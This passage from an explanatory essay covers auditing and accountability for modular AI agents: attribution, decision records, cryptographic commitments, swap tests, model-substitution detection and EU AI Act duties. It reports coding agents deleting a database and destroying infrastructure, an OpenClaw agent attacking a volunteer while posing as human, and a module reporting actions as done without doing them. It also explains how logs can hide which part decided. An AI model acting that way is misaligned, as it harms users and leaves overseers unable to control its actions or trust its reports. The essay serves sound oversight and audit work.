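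If the logs are missing, an auditor may still be able to estimate which agent wrote each passage. Nian and colleagues tested a method that slightly alters the statistical pattern of each agent's words as the agent writes them, which an auditor with the key can later detect. With four to six agents working together, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, other methods had agent-level attribution scores of 0 to 4.2 percent. This method scored 21.5 to 24.5 percent, which is still far too low to hold anyone responsible for a particular passage.

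The method also can't recover a rule version that nobody stored. If a firm leaves a March log unprotected and signs it in June, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since June.

The tests are good evidence that the individual parts are practical, but all the tools came from members of the same group, who haven't yet combined them in a complete audit of one deployed agent.

### What different systems record by default

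How much of a record a system produces without extra work depends on how it makes decisions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four types of system on six properties of a decision record. In the table, "full" means the system produces the evidence because of how it is built, and "partial" means it needs extra tools or logging. "None" combines two of the paper's ratings, for evidence that can't exist in that design and evidence that stays hidden inside a model.

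| Property | Rule engine | Machine learning plus rules | Machine learning with human review | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the decision | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Decision logic | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Thresholds or boundaries | Full | Full | Partial | None |
| Indicators of decision quality | Full | Partial | Partial | None |
| Overrides and escalations | Full | Full | Partial | None |
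| Time and order | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Properties rated full | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

These scores come from one author, Solozobov, who reasoned about what each design would produce and didn't count fields in running systems. The designs rank in the same order if a partial rating counts for half a point, with totals of 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1.

Solozobov uses "agentic systems" to mean systems in which one model splits a goal among several agents, which may delegate further, so the zero for that category does not apply to every AI agent. A single refund agent whose model estimates fraud and whose rules choose the action is closer to the second column.

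Some of the ratings are also debatable. Conventional machine learning gets the top rating for decision logic because a firm can store the trained model and rerun it, even though nobody can read its reasoning. A firm that runs its own language model could probably rerun many of its decisions too, if it stored the model and the random numbers it used. The difference between the two ratings for decision logic may therefore depend partly on whether the firm controls the model.

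Combining a model with rules makes it harder to trace faults that involve both. In Solozobov's example, a transaction gets a fraud score of 0.72, passes because the review threshold is 0.75, and turns out to be fraudulent. To find the fault, an auditor needs the score, the path through the rules, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it. One team may own the model and another the rules, and they may keep separate logs for different lengths of time.

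A complete record can also preserve a mistake. If out-of-date account data lowers a score from 0.85 to 0.62, the record will accurately show the 0.62 that was used, and the decision will look like any other low-risk approval. A fraudster who is approved won't complain and prompt an investigation, as a refused customer might.

*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses "container fallacy" to mean the assumption that having logs means having enough evidence. The paper discusses three incidents involving coding agents: Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025, Cursor ran a destructive command in August 2025, and Claude Code destroyed cloud infrastructure in February 2026. Records document the destructive action in each case, but no single record establishes what authorised it. Solozobov recommends checking separately for evidence of who acted, on whose authority,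 under which policy and with what effect. A firewall log, for instance, can show that the firewall allowed a command but not what the command did to the database.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

The refused customer may want to know whether the firm treated other customers the same way. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call this procedural regularity: the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case. They list four properties that computer systems can guarantee:

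- The system used the same rule for every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

Publishing the rule would help, but fraudsters could use it to design claims that score just below the threshold. Publishing it also wouldn't prove that the firm had used that rule on a particular customer. Ordinary logs don't prove this either, because the firm can rewrite them.

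A cryptographic commitment lets the firm prove later which rule it had, without publishing the rule now. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. In one common construction, the firm takes the file containing its rule, R, and a long random key, k, and computes

c = H(R, k)

where H is a hash function. It publishes c in February, perhaps in a newspaper, and keeps R and k secret. If the customer goes to court in June, the firm gives R and k to the court, which repeats the calculation. If the result matches c, the firm had that exact rule in February. In practice, nobody can work out R from c or find a different rule that gives the same c.

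The key matters because simple rules are easy to guess. Without it, outsiders who knew that the rule had the form "refuse above x", with x in hundredths, could hash about a hundred versions and see which one matched.

The commitment proves that the firm had the rule, but not that the agent used it. For that, Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The firm commits separately to the rule, to the inputs in one case and to the outcome. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome. If the firm uses the same commitment to the rule for every customer, the public can verify that everyone got the same rule without seeing the rule or anyone's data. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for governments that uses the same tools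 and is designed so that nobody can back-date a record.

A rule that involves chance, such as softmax, could occasionally refuse almost anyone, so a dishonest firm could rerun it until it got the refusal it wanted. Kroll and colleagues recommend generating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value that the firm doesn't control. This value could, for example, combine a number supplied by the customer with one the firm had committed to earlier.

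A firm can still publish a meaningless commitment or refuse to open a real one. Others would know that it had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and a court might assume the worst. The proof also doesn't establish that the rule is fair or that the inputs are right. If a language model estimated the 0.15, a proof about the threshold rule doesn't check that number. A small, separate decision module has a real advantage here, because extending the proof to the model's whole computation would take far more computation than covering a few lines of code.

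### A ledger with a proof

Commitments protect evidence about a rule, but an agent also needs to record every decision it makes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) builds this into an agent design called Agentic Redux. Several agents each see only part of the system's state and can only propose changes. A separate component, the meta-agent, sees the whole state and checks every proposal against a list of invariants, rules that must always hold.

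In Sterling's example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, so agents acting independently could approve both and overspend by $5,000. The meta-agent would approve the first proposal and reject the second.

The meta-agent adds exactly one entry to a ledger for each proposal, recording whether the proposal was approved, rejected or escalated. Entries for rejections and escalations also include the reason. Nobody can change or remove entries, so an auditor can go through the decisions in order.

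Sterling proves two main theorems about a mathematical model of this design. The first is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, however badly the agents behave. This holds because only the meta-agent can change the state, and it checks the new state before each change. The second is that the ledger grows by one entry per decision, no other step writes to it, and entries never change. A language model wrote about 90 percent of the appendix containing the formal proofs, and Sterling found errors in earlier versions.

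The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The invariants express the real policy. If someone enters the budget as 1,000,000 dollars, the meta-agent will enforce that figure.
- The surrounding software records outside facts correctly.
- The running program behaves like the mathematical model. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a second layer of monitoring.

Some versions add a human counselor, who decides escalated cases and may break an invariant. The ledger still records the counselor's decisions, but the first theorem holds only if every one respects the invariants. The proof also assumes that all other activity stops while the counselor decides. This pause might suit a medical decision but could be impractical for a busy refund service.

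The ledger is better evidence of what the agents were allowed to do than of why they did it. For a 200-dollar refund, it would show that the payment kept the firm within its budget. It would include the fraud estimate and the agent's decision rule only if the designers had made them part of the proposal or the state.

### Tracing the Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was able to trace the system's failure through several of its parts because the car had recorded each part's output separately. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

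| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
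| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the classifier never identified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification. Each time it did, the path predictor discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane when she was walking across the road. Nothing in those predictions required the planner to brake.

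When the system placed her in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such emergencies, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision. The system was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it started a plan to slow gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

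The planner and the emergency procedure worked as their designers intended. An investigator with only the braking commands would have known that the car reacted too late, but not whether to blame the sensors, the classifier, the path predictor or the braking rule. The software version was also useful because Uber's other Volvo test cars of that model ran the same system, so the faults weren't limited to one car.

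Uber supplied the main data, but the car's standard Volvo modules had also recorded much of the same information about its movement, and the two sources agreed. The operator told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash. But according to the tablet's data, she hadn't touched it in the last 19 minutes, and a camera showed her looking down for most of the final six seconds.

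Some gaps remained in the record. A communication delay made it unclear whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system left no data because it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because the car's brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands from them. With no data from its own system, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

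Investigators also couldn't learn from the logs why Uber had chosen the one-second delay. The company told them it was worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Those findings required evidence about people and company practices as well as software.

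After the crash, Uber changed the path predictor to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Because Uber had changed several parts, that result doesn't show how much any one change would have helped.

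## Testing whether the named module really makes the decision

A complete, signed decision record can still be misleading about which part of the agent made the decision. Suppose the refund agent runs its threshold rule, logs the rule's answer as the decision, and then does whatever the language model suggested. If the rule and the model agree on 95 percent of claims, an auditor who compares ten logged answers with what the agent did has about a 60 percent chance of finding no mismatch.

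### An audit of 25 named modules

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited an agent system whose documentation claims 25 mechanisms from cognitive science. They include causal reasoning, theory of mind (working out what others believe) and a global workspace, which comes from a theory of consciousness in which parts of the mind compete to broadcast their contents to the rest. For each module, the audit asked four questions and required line numbers as evidence:

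- What does the code compute?
- Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple shortcut with a grander name, a stub, or something that doesn't match its name at all?
- Does the computed value reach any output?
- What side effects does the code have?

For the third question, a value counted as reaching the output only if it influenced which code ran next or what the agent returned. Text in a log or on a screen didn't count unless it could change the agent's behaviour.

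None of the 25 modules influenced control flow. In 18 of them, the value never reached an output. Four others produced only unused metadata or decoration, such as the prefix "[FIRM]" on a piece of text. One did a real calculation and discarded it. Another could report actions as successful without carrying them out. The last ended in a working call to a language model but used none of the seven results it had computed before it.

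Checking for side effects also revealed a fault in a memory module, which reset the random number generator that the whole program shared. The module's own value reached no output, but the reset changed a coin flip in another module. An engineer who deleted the memory module as useless could therefore have changed results elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of idle wiring, in which a module looks connected but contributes nothing:

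| Kind | Example from the audit | What it might look like in a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connected but never called | A "thalamic filter" has links to four modules and calls none of them | The agent loads the refund rule at startup and never runs it |
| Called but inert | A method for broadcasting between two "hemispheres" contains no instructions | The agent calls a policy check that is an empty function |
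| Called but content-blind | The global workspace gives 200 different contents the same consciousness score, 0.3867 | The rule runs but never reads the fraud estimate |

A list of the functions that ran would show the second and third kinds working normally.

### Experiments and repairs

Anyone who reads the code can see most of these faults. To measure them, Chen and colleagues ran 12 experiments, 11 on modules in this system and one on a second system. They wrote 61 criteria before collecting the data. The results confirmed 53, falsified five and partly settled two. The remaining one was ambiguous because of its wording. Many of the criteria predicted a fault, so a confirmation often meant a module had failed as expected. For example, a module that allocates attention exceeded its total budget in all 100 trials.

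Two repairs tested whether the audit could distinguish a disconnected mechanism from one that didn't exist. The first was to the system's planner, which solved only one of 36 test tasks. Among other faults, it compared an accumulated cost with a limit on the number of steps. Fixing four defects was predicted to be enough, but the planner then solved only 23 tasks. Fixing a fifth allowed it to solve all 36. The second repair connected a discarded calculation in a controller and cut the controller's error by 52 percent, though in a single run on a task chosen to suit it.

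The repaired planner is called a "least-action planner", but its search still never uses the action term, and the researchers left that unchanged. A perfect task score therefore didn't show that the planner was doing the computation it is named for.

The second system had a different problem. It measures how integrated its own activity is and has a valid check for whether the result could be due to chance. But a lookup table omitted the component that was selected in the test, so the check never ran and the system classified pure noise as integrated.

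The audit is good evidence that module names can be badly misleading, but it can't show how often they are. It covers one repository, which the researchers don't name, plus one module of another. Language-model sessions read the code, and nobody measured whether different auditors would reach the same verdicts. The experiments contradicted none of the verdicts they tested, but 14 of the 25 modules had no experiment, and the researchers revised two of the experimental plans during the study. Since no module in the main system passed, the audit gives little idea of how often the method would wrongly fail a working module.

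### Replacing a module and counting the changed actions

Anyone who can run a copy of an agent can do a simpler test. They replace the module with a constant answer, a random choice or a different rule, keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent's final action changes. The copy should have its payments switched off.

Suppose a refund module pays 70 of 100 past claims, passes 20 to a person and refuses 10. Three agents contain this module. Agent A carries out the module's answer. In agent B, the language model decides, and the module's answer only goes into the log. In agent C, the language model reads the module's answer as advice.

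| Replacement | Module answers changed | Actions changed, A | Actions changed, B | Actions changed, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always refuse | 90 | 90 | 5 | 31 |
| Random choice of the three | 67 | 67 | 4 | 22 |
| Stricter rule | 15 | 15 | 3 | 8 |

A rough measure of the module's influence is

influence ≈ (C − C₀) / M

where C is the number of actions that change with the replacement, C₀ is the number that change in a rerun, and M is the number of module answers that change. With "always refuse", the influence is 90/90, or 100 percent, in agent A, about 1 percent in B and 30 percent in C. All three agents could have the same diagram and the same log format.

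As in other swap tests, the rerun shows how much changes by chance. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which tested whether memory changed how models played games, similarly counted a change only if it was larger than the spread between runs with different random seeds. One model's change in the card game Goofspiel was too small to count.

The result also depends on the replacement. "Always pay" could change at most 30 answers here, and only two if the module already paid 98 claims. Replacing the answer also can't show whether the module reads the claim. A module that passed every claim to a person without reading it would still have 100 percent influence in agent A. The tester can check for this by giving the module another claim's inputs and seeing whether its answers change.

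If replacing the module changes no action in 100 cases, the true rate of changed actions could still be as high as about 3 percent. The cases also have to include some in which the module should affect the action. When two modules can each block a payment, replacing one with "always pay" may change nothing because the other still blocks it, so the tester should also replace both together.

### Why one replacement isn't enough

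Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran a version of this test on agents doing household tasks in a text game. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model scored four possible actions, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. The researchers changed only the note that the model read beside each action. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B chose a best action.

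| Note beside each action | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.3 |
| Filler text of the same length | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction of the result | 85.2 |
| The model's predictions, shuffled among the actions | 78.2 |
| The true result | 93.8 |
| The true result with success and failure reversed | 77.8 |

The shuffled and reversed notes show that the agent used what it read, though a tester who only removed the model's predictions might have concluded that it ignored them. The model's own predictions did not help with single decisions because they mostly repeated what the agent already knew or were wrong. But over whole games, they raised the success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 percent.

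A random replacement can also show which part of a module is useful. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* describes a monitor that warns an agent about faults and gives it information for recovering. Adding the monitor improved task completion, but moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run made a difference of only 0.88 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.39 to 6.14. The recovery information helped, but there was no clear evidence that the timing of the warnings did.

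The test also works on model-driven agents, by replacing the model's written reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave an agent a task in which a file was locked and moving it would break a rule. The agent never moved the file when it used the reasoning it had written for that task. Given reasoning it had written for an unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 cases. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed whether it moved the file in just one case. The reasoning as a whole affected the action, but an auditor who picked out the sentence about the lock as the reason would probably have been wrong.

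### ARC-AGENT and proofs of an optimal choice

Some decision modules can produce evidence that their answer was the best one available. To study what such evidence establishes, Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, built ARC-AGENT, an investment agent with no language model. Each month, it divides money among ten assets in a simulated market that switches between growth, stagnation and crisis. A detector estimates the market's current state, a generator draws 512 possible sets of returns, and a fixed solver chooses how much to put in each asset, up to 25 percent of the total.

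The solver logs its answer with the values needed to check the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that an optimal answer must satisfy. As a small example, suppose the agent chooses only x, the share of its money to put in one risky asset. It has to minimise

f(x) = x² − x, with x ≤ 0.25

where x² is a penalty for risk and x is the expected gain. The solver returns x = 0.25 and a multiplier λ = 0.5, which measures how strongly the limit restricts the choice. An auditor checks four conditions:

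- x ≤ 0.25, so the choice is allowed.
- λ ≥ 0.
- 2x − 1 + λ = 0, which holds because 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.
- λ(x − 0.25) = 0, so the multiplier is positive only if the choice is at the limit.

Because f curves upwards everywhere, these conditions prove that no permitted x gives a lower value. The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust the solver or rerun it. The proof holds even if something other than the named solver produced the answer.

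The proof doesn't show that the inputs were right. If the expected gain is really 0.2x, the best choice is 0.1. The four checks would still pass for 0.25 because they use the same wrong gain as the solver. The same limit applies to a refund module that relies on a wrong fraud estimate.

ARC-AGENT had this problem. Even when Alzahrani told the generator the true state of the market, its scenarios reproduced only 29 percent of the real difference in average returns between growth and crisis periods. The solver's records were complete throughout. In five exploratory runs, the agent's average return divided by its volatility was 0.56. Replacing the generator with a simple method that resampled past returns from the same market state raised that ratio to 0.85.

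The proof also covers only the solver's answer, which ARC-AGENT adjusts before acting. It cuts any share above the limit, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the shares added up to 0.98 after cutting, rescaling would raise a share of 0.25 to about 0.255, which is over the limit. A separate check found no such violations in the reported runs, but it doesn't show that the final actions were optimal. Alzahrani suggests using the solver's answer unchanged if it passes the checks and a fallback if it doesn't, but didn't test this. Nobody has yet tested whether an auditor can reconstruct the reason for a trade from the log.

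Replacement tests on ARC-AGENT also show why a "no change" result can be hard to interpret. Replacing the detector's estimates with the true market state made no detectable difference. But the generator lost most of that information, so a better detector might still help an agent with a better generator. Alzahrani therefore records the detector's value as "unresolved". A later part of a refund agent could hide an effect in the same way. If the day's budget has run out and a gateway blocks every payment, replacing a module that outputs "pay" with one that outputs "refuse" might not change whether anyone gets money.

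In another test, Alzahrani bypassed the gate that decides whether the generator's scenarios are good enough to use. The agent's performance barely changed, its largest loss from a peak was slightly smaller, and every solver record was still complete. An auditor who saw only those results and records would not have known the gate had been bypassed.

### Checking that the audited version is in use

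A module can pass all these tests in a copy of the agent while customers deal with a different version. For a small decision module, a cryptographic commitment can tie each decision to the audited code. A language model that another company runs is harder to check, because the integrator may see only the text it returns. If the company substitutes a cheaper model, the fraud estimates can change.

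There is evidence that some sellers substitute a different model for the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official services aren't available. It identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests) from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. These services are probably much less trustworthy than official ones, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the whole market. A failed test also doesn't prove substitution, and an endpoint that passes could still switch models later.

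Honest providers may add hidden instructions or change settings that affect a model's text, which makes it harder to detect a substituted model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses. Its test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and compares its choices with those of a trusted copy. It uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. When the researchers added system prompts to unchanged models, it raised a false alarm in one of 15 cases, compared with ten for a test that compares the text directly and eight for the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

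AgentProv is less useful when a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. It missed mixtures in which half the answers came from a smaller OpenAI model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each returned answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

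Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the test first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate differences would explain.

API-TAIL detected a provider that substituted another model for 10 percent of requests in at least 69 percent of simulated audits, for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in service charges. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. But API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release on long answers, even when that model supplied a quarter of them. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

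An undetected substitution between similar models could still change some refund decisions. To detect one, a firm could regularly send the model a fixed set of old claims and compare the new estimates with the stored ones. It should keep some of the test cases private so that a substitute can't be trained on them. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, the small model passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones.

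## Who answers for a decision made by assembled parts

An auditor can identify which module refused a claim without learning who has to answer for the refusal. Several firms may have supplied parts of the agent, and each may be able to show that its own part worked.

Suppose an honest customer whose present had arrived broken made the 200-dollar claim that the threshold rule refused, which had a fraud estimate of 0.15. The model is calibrated overall, as its maker promised, but only 3 percent of the claims for presents that it scores at 0.15 are fraudulent.

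| Role | Contribution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Trained the model that estimates fraud | The estimates are accurate overall, and nobody promised accuracy for presents |
| Author of the decision module | Wrote the threshold rule | The rule correctly refused a claim above the threshold |
| Integrator | Connected the model, the module and the payment service | Each part received its inputs in the right format |
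| Operator (the shop) | Uses the agent on its customers | Staff followed the integrator's manual |
| Person who set the parameter (a manager at the shop) | Lowered the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 | The settings page allowed any value from 0.05 to 0.50 |

All five defences are true. The customer would have got the money if the estimate had been 0.03 or if the threshold had stayed at 0.20. The estimate and the threshold therefore both caused the refusal, and rerunning the claim with one of them changed can't show how to divide the blame.

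It helps to ask what each party knew and could have prevented. The model's maker has never seen the shop's orders, and the module's author has never seen the model's estimates. The integrator had both parts and could have tested them together on different kinds of order, so it seems the most responsible when the agent is new. The shop becomes more responsible as complaints about presents come in, because only the shop sees them. If the shop had also written the module and assembled the agent, it would have no separate integrator or module author to blame.

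In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of knowledge in regulated businesses such as banks. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and a bank that knows how it uses a model may not know about those failures. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but give its suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. For refunds, the customer would need to complain only to the shop, which could then pursue its suppliers.

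### How modular work narrows responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for considering how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that these questions were outside their responsibility, or that they had no power to address them. Many worked on modules that others would later build into products, and they tended to see possible harms as a matter for the next or previous person in the chain.

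This attitude is partly reasonable. Someone who writes a general threshold module can't investigate every shop that might install it. But if the integrator assumes the author has checked the module for fairness, and the author assumes the integrator will, nobody checks. The interviews are good evidence of how engineers think about their work, but they don't show that modular products cause more harm than products from a single team.

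*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds that firms often can't see far along the chain, and calls the limit of a firm's view its "accountability horizon". The shop knows its integrator, but may not know which company's model the integrator uses or where that company got its data. Many suppliers also run their part as an online service, so they keep control of it after the sale and can change it.

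These chains can be very large. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Public documents leave out private deals, so such a map may show that one firm supplies another without showing which of them agreed to answer for a fault.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, meaning that nobody is available who can explain what happened, submit to judgment and face the consequences. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived 20 conditions that contribute to this, in nine categories. One is the spread of responsibility across firms. As a machine-learning engineer put it, a developer can say "I am just using someone else's component." Another is nominal responsibility,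 where the person formally in charge has no authority to intervene.

They turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using three public sources. They found 17 of the 20. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent had presented itself as a human coder, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw's licence also disclaims all liability.

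The count of 17 is less informative than it looks because three of the questions concern whether the agent is a legal person, resembles a natural person, or can understand and learn from consequences. Almost every current agent would fail all three, including a refund agent whose owner pays for every mistake. A licence also generally binds only the people who accept it, and the volunteer hadn't agreed to anything.

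Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the conditions can be fixed. A company can usually solve confusion among its own staff by assigning clear duties. Others would require new laws or different commercial incentives. Only a few, such as software's inability to feel punishment, are beyond any reform, and there the law can still make a person or firm liable. Five parties could answer for the refund agent, so the problem is choosing among them.

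### When a named owner helps

There is also a good case that explicit modules make responsibility clearer. A manager can read the whole refund table, then sign and date it. If the table refuses too many honest customers, the firm knows whom to ask and which row to change. Nobody can sign off the refund policy inside a language model in the same way, because nobody can read it.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) lends this view some support. It criticizes AI supply chains for having too little modularity for people to find, isolate and correct failures. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's interviews, because software can have many separate suppliers and still lack parts that anyone can test or replace separately.

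Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A separate refund module makes it easier to stop the refusals, find the other customers the same rule affected, and change the rule, but it does little to determine who pays compensation.

A signature is most meaningful when the signer can change the rule or switch it off, and learns when a component that feeds it changes. If the integrator installs a new fraud model without telling the shop, the manager still owns the table but no longer knows what a score of 0.15 means. This is close to the nominal responsibility that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

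Modules are most likely to clarify responsibility within one firm, or between a few firms whose contracts require notice of changes and access to records. They are more likely to blur it when many suppliers keep their tests confidential and update their parts without warning. In either case, someone also has to answer for how the parts work together. If one person signs off on the model that makes the estimates and another on the table that sets the thresholds, neither has agreed to answer for errors caused by combining a bad estimate with a strict threshold.

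### Replacing a module under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on one firm, the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the one that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. If an integrator sells an agent to a shop under its own name, the integrator is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

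The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not refunds. Suppose the integrator also sells the shop an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments. A language model estimates the chance that a customer will default, and a decision module approves the customer, refuses, or passes the case to a person.

The duties for such systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028. Under Article 111(2), agents already on the market before the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing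 a decision module could therefore bring an older agent under the Act.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, including credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A later swap counts as a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

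If replacing the decision procedure counts as a substantial modification, *Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use the system. *Article 25* makes a deployer or other third party the provider if it makes such a modification. The table applies these rules to the instalment agent.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Provider afterwards |
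|---|---|---|
| The integrator installs a module that the original assessment covered | No | Integrator |
| The shop moves the cut-off within a range that the assessment covered | No | Integrator |
| The integrator installs an unplanned module that makes more errors | Probably | Integrator, which must assess the agent again |
| The shop installs the same unplanned module itself | Probably | Shop |

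Swapping a module doesn't automatically change who the provider is. An integrator that sells the agent under its own name is already the provider. The shop takes over that role only if its swap is substantial, if it puts its own name on the agent, or if it changes the agent's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk under Article 25, such as using an agent sold only for refunds to approve credit. The module's author normally remains a supplier. But if the author sent an unplanned update straight to a running agent, a regulator could argue that the author was the third party that modified it.

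A shop that becomes the provider takes on the duties for the whole agent, including a language model it has never been able to inspect. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) has required it to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

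It is often unclear whether a swap affects compliance. Recital 128, part of the Act's introductory text, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new software architecture as an example. Article 3(23) is narrower because it requires an actual effect on compliance. An integrator could argue that a new module behind the same interface leaves the architecture unchanged, but that argument would be weaker if a language model replaced a decision table.

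Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company's personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how a hiring system weighs candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. Nobody changes any code, but the risks may still change. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, because the answer depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment.

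Providers can therefore plan for replacement. The instalment agent's assessment could cover any module that uses the same four inputs, wrongly refuses at most 5 percent of reliable customers in a specified test, and passes borderline cases to a person. Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes only for systems that continue to learn after sale, but the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the assessment foresaw. A broad plan allows more swaps without a new assessment and leaves the integrator responsible for them, while a narrow plan makes the shop more likely to become the provider. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for providers.

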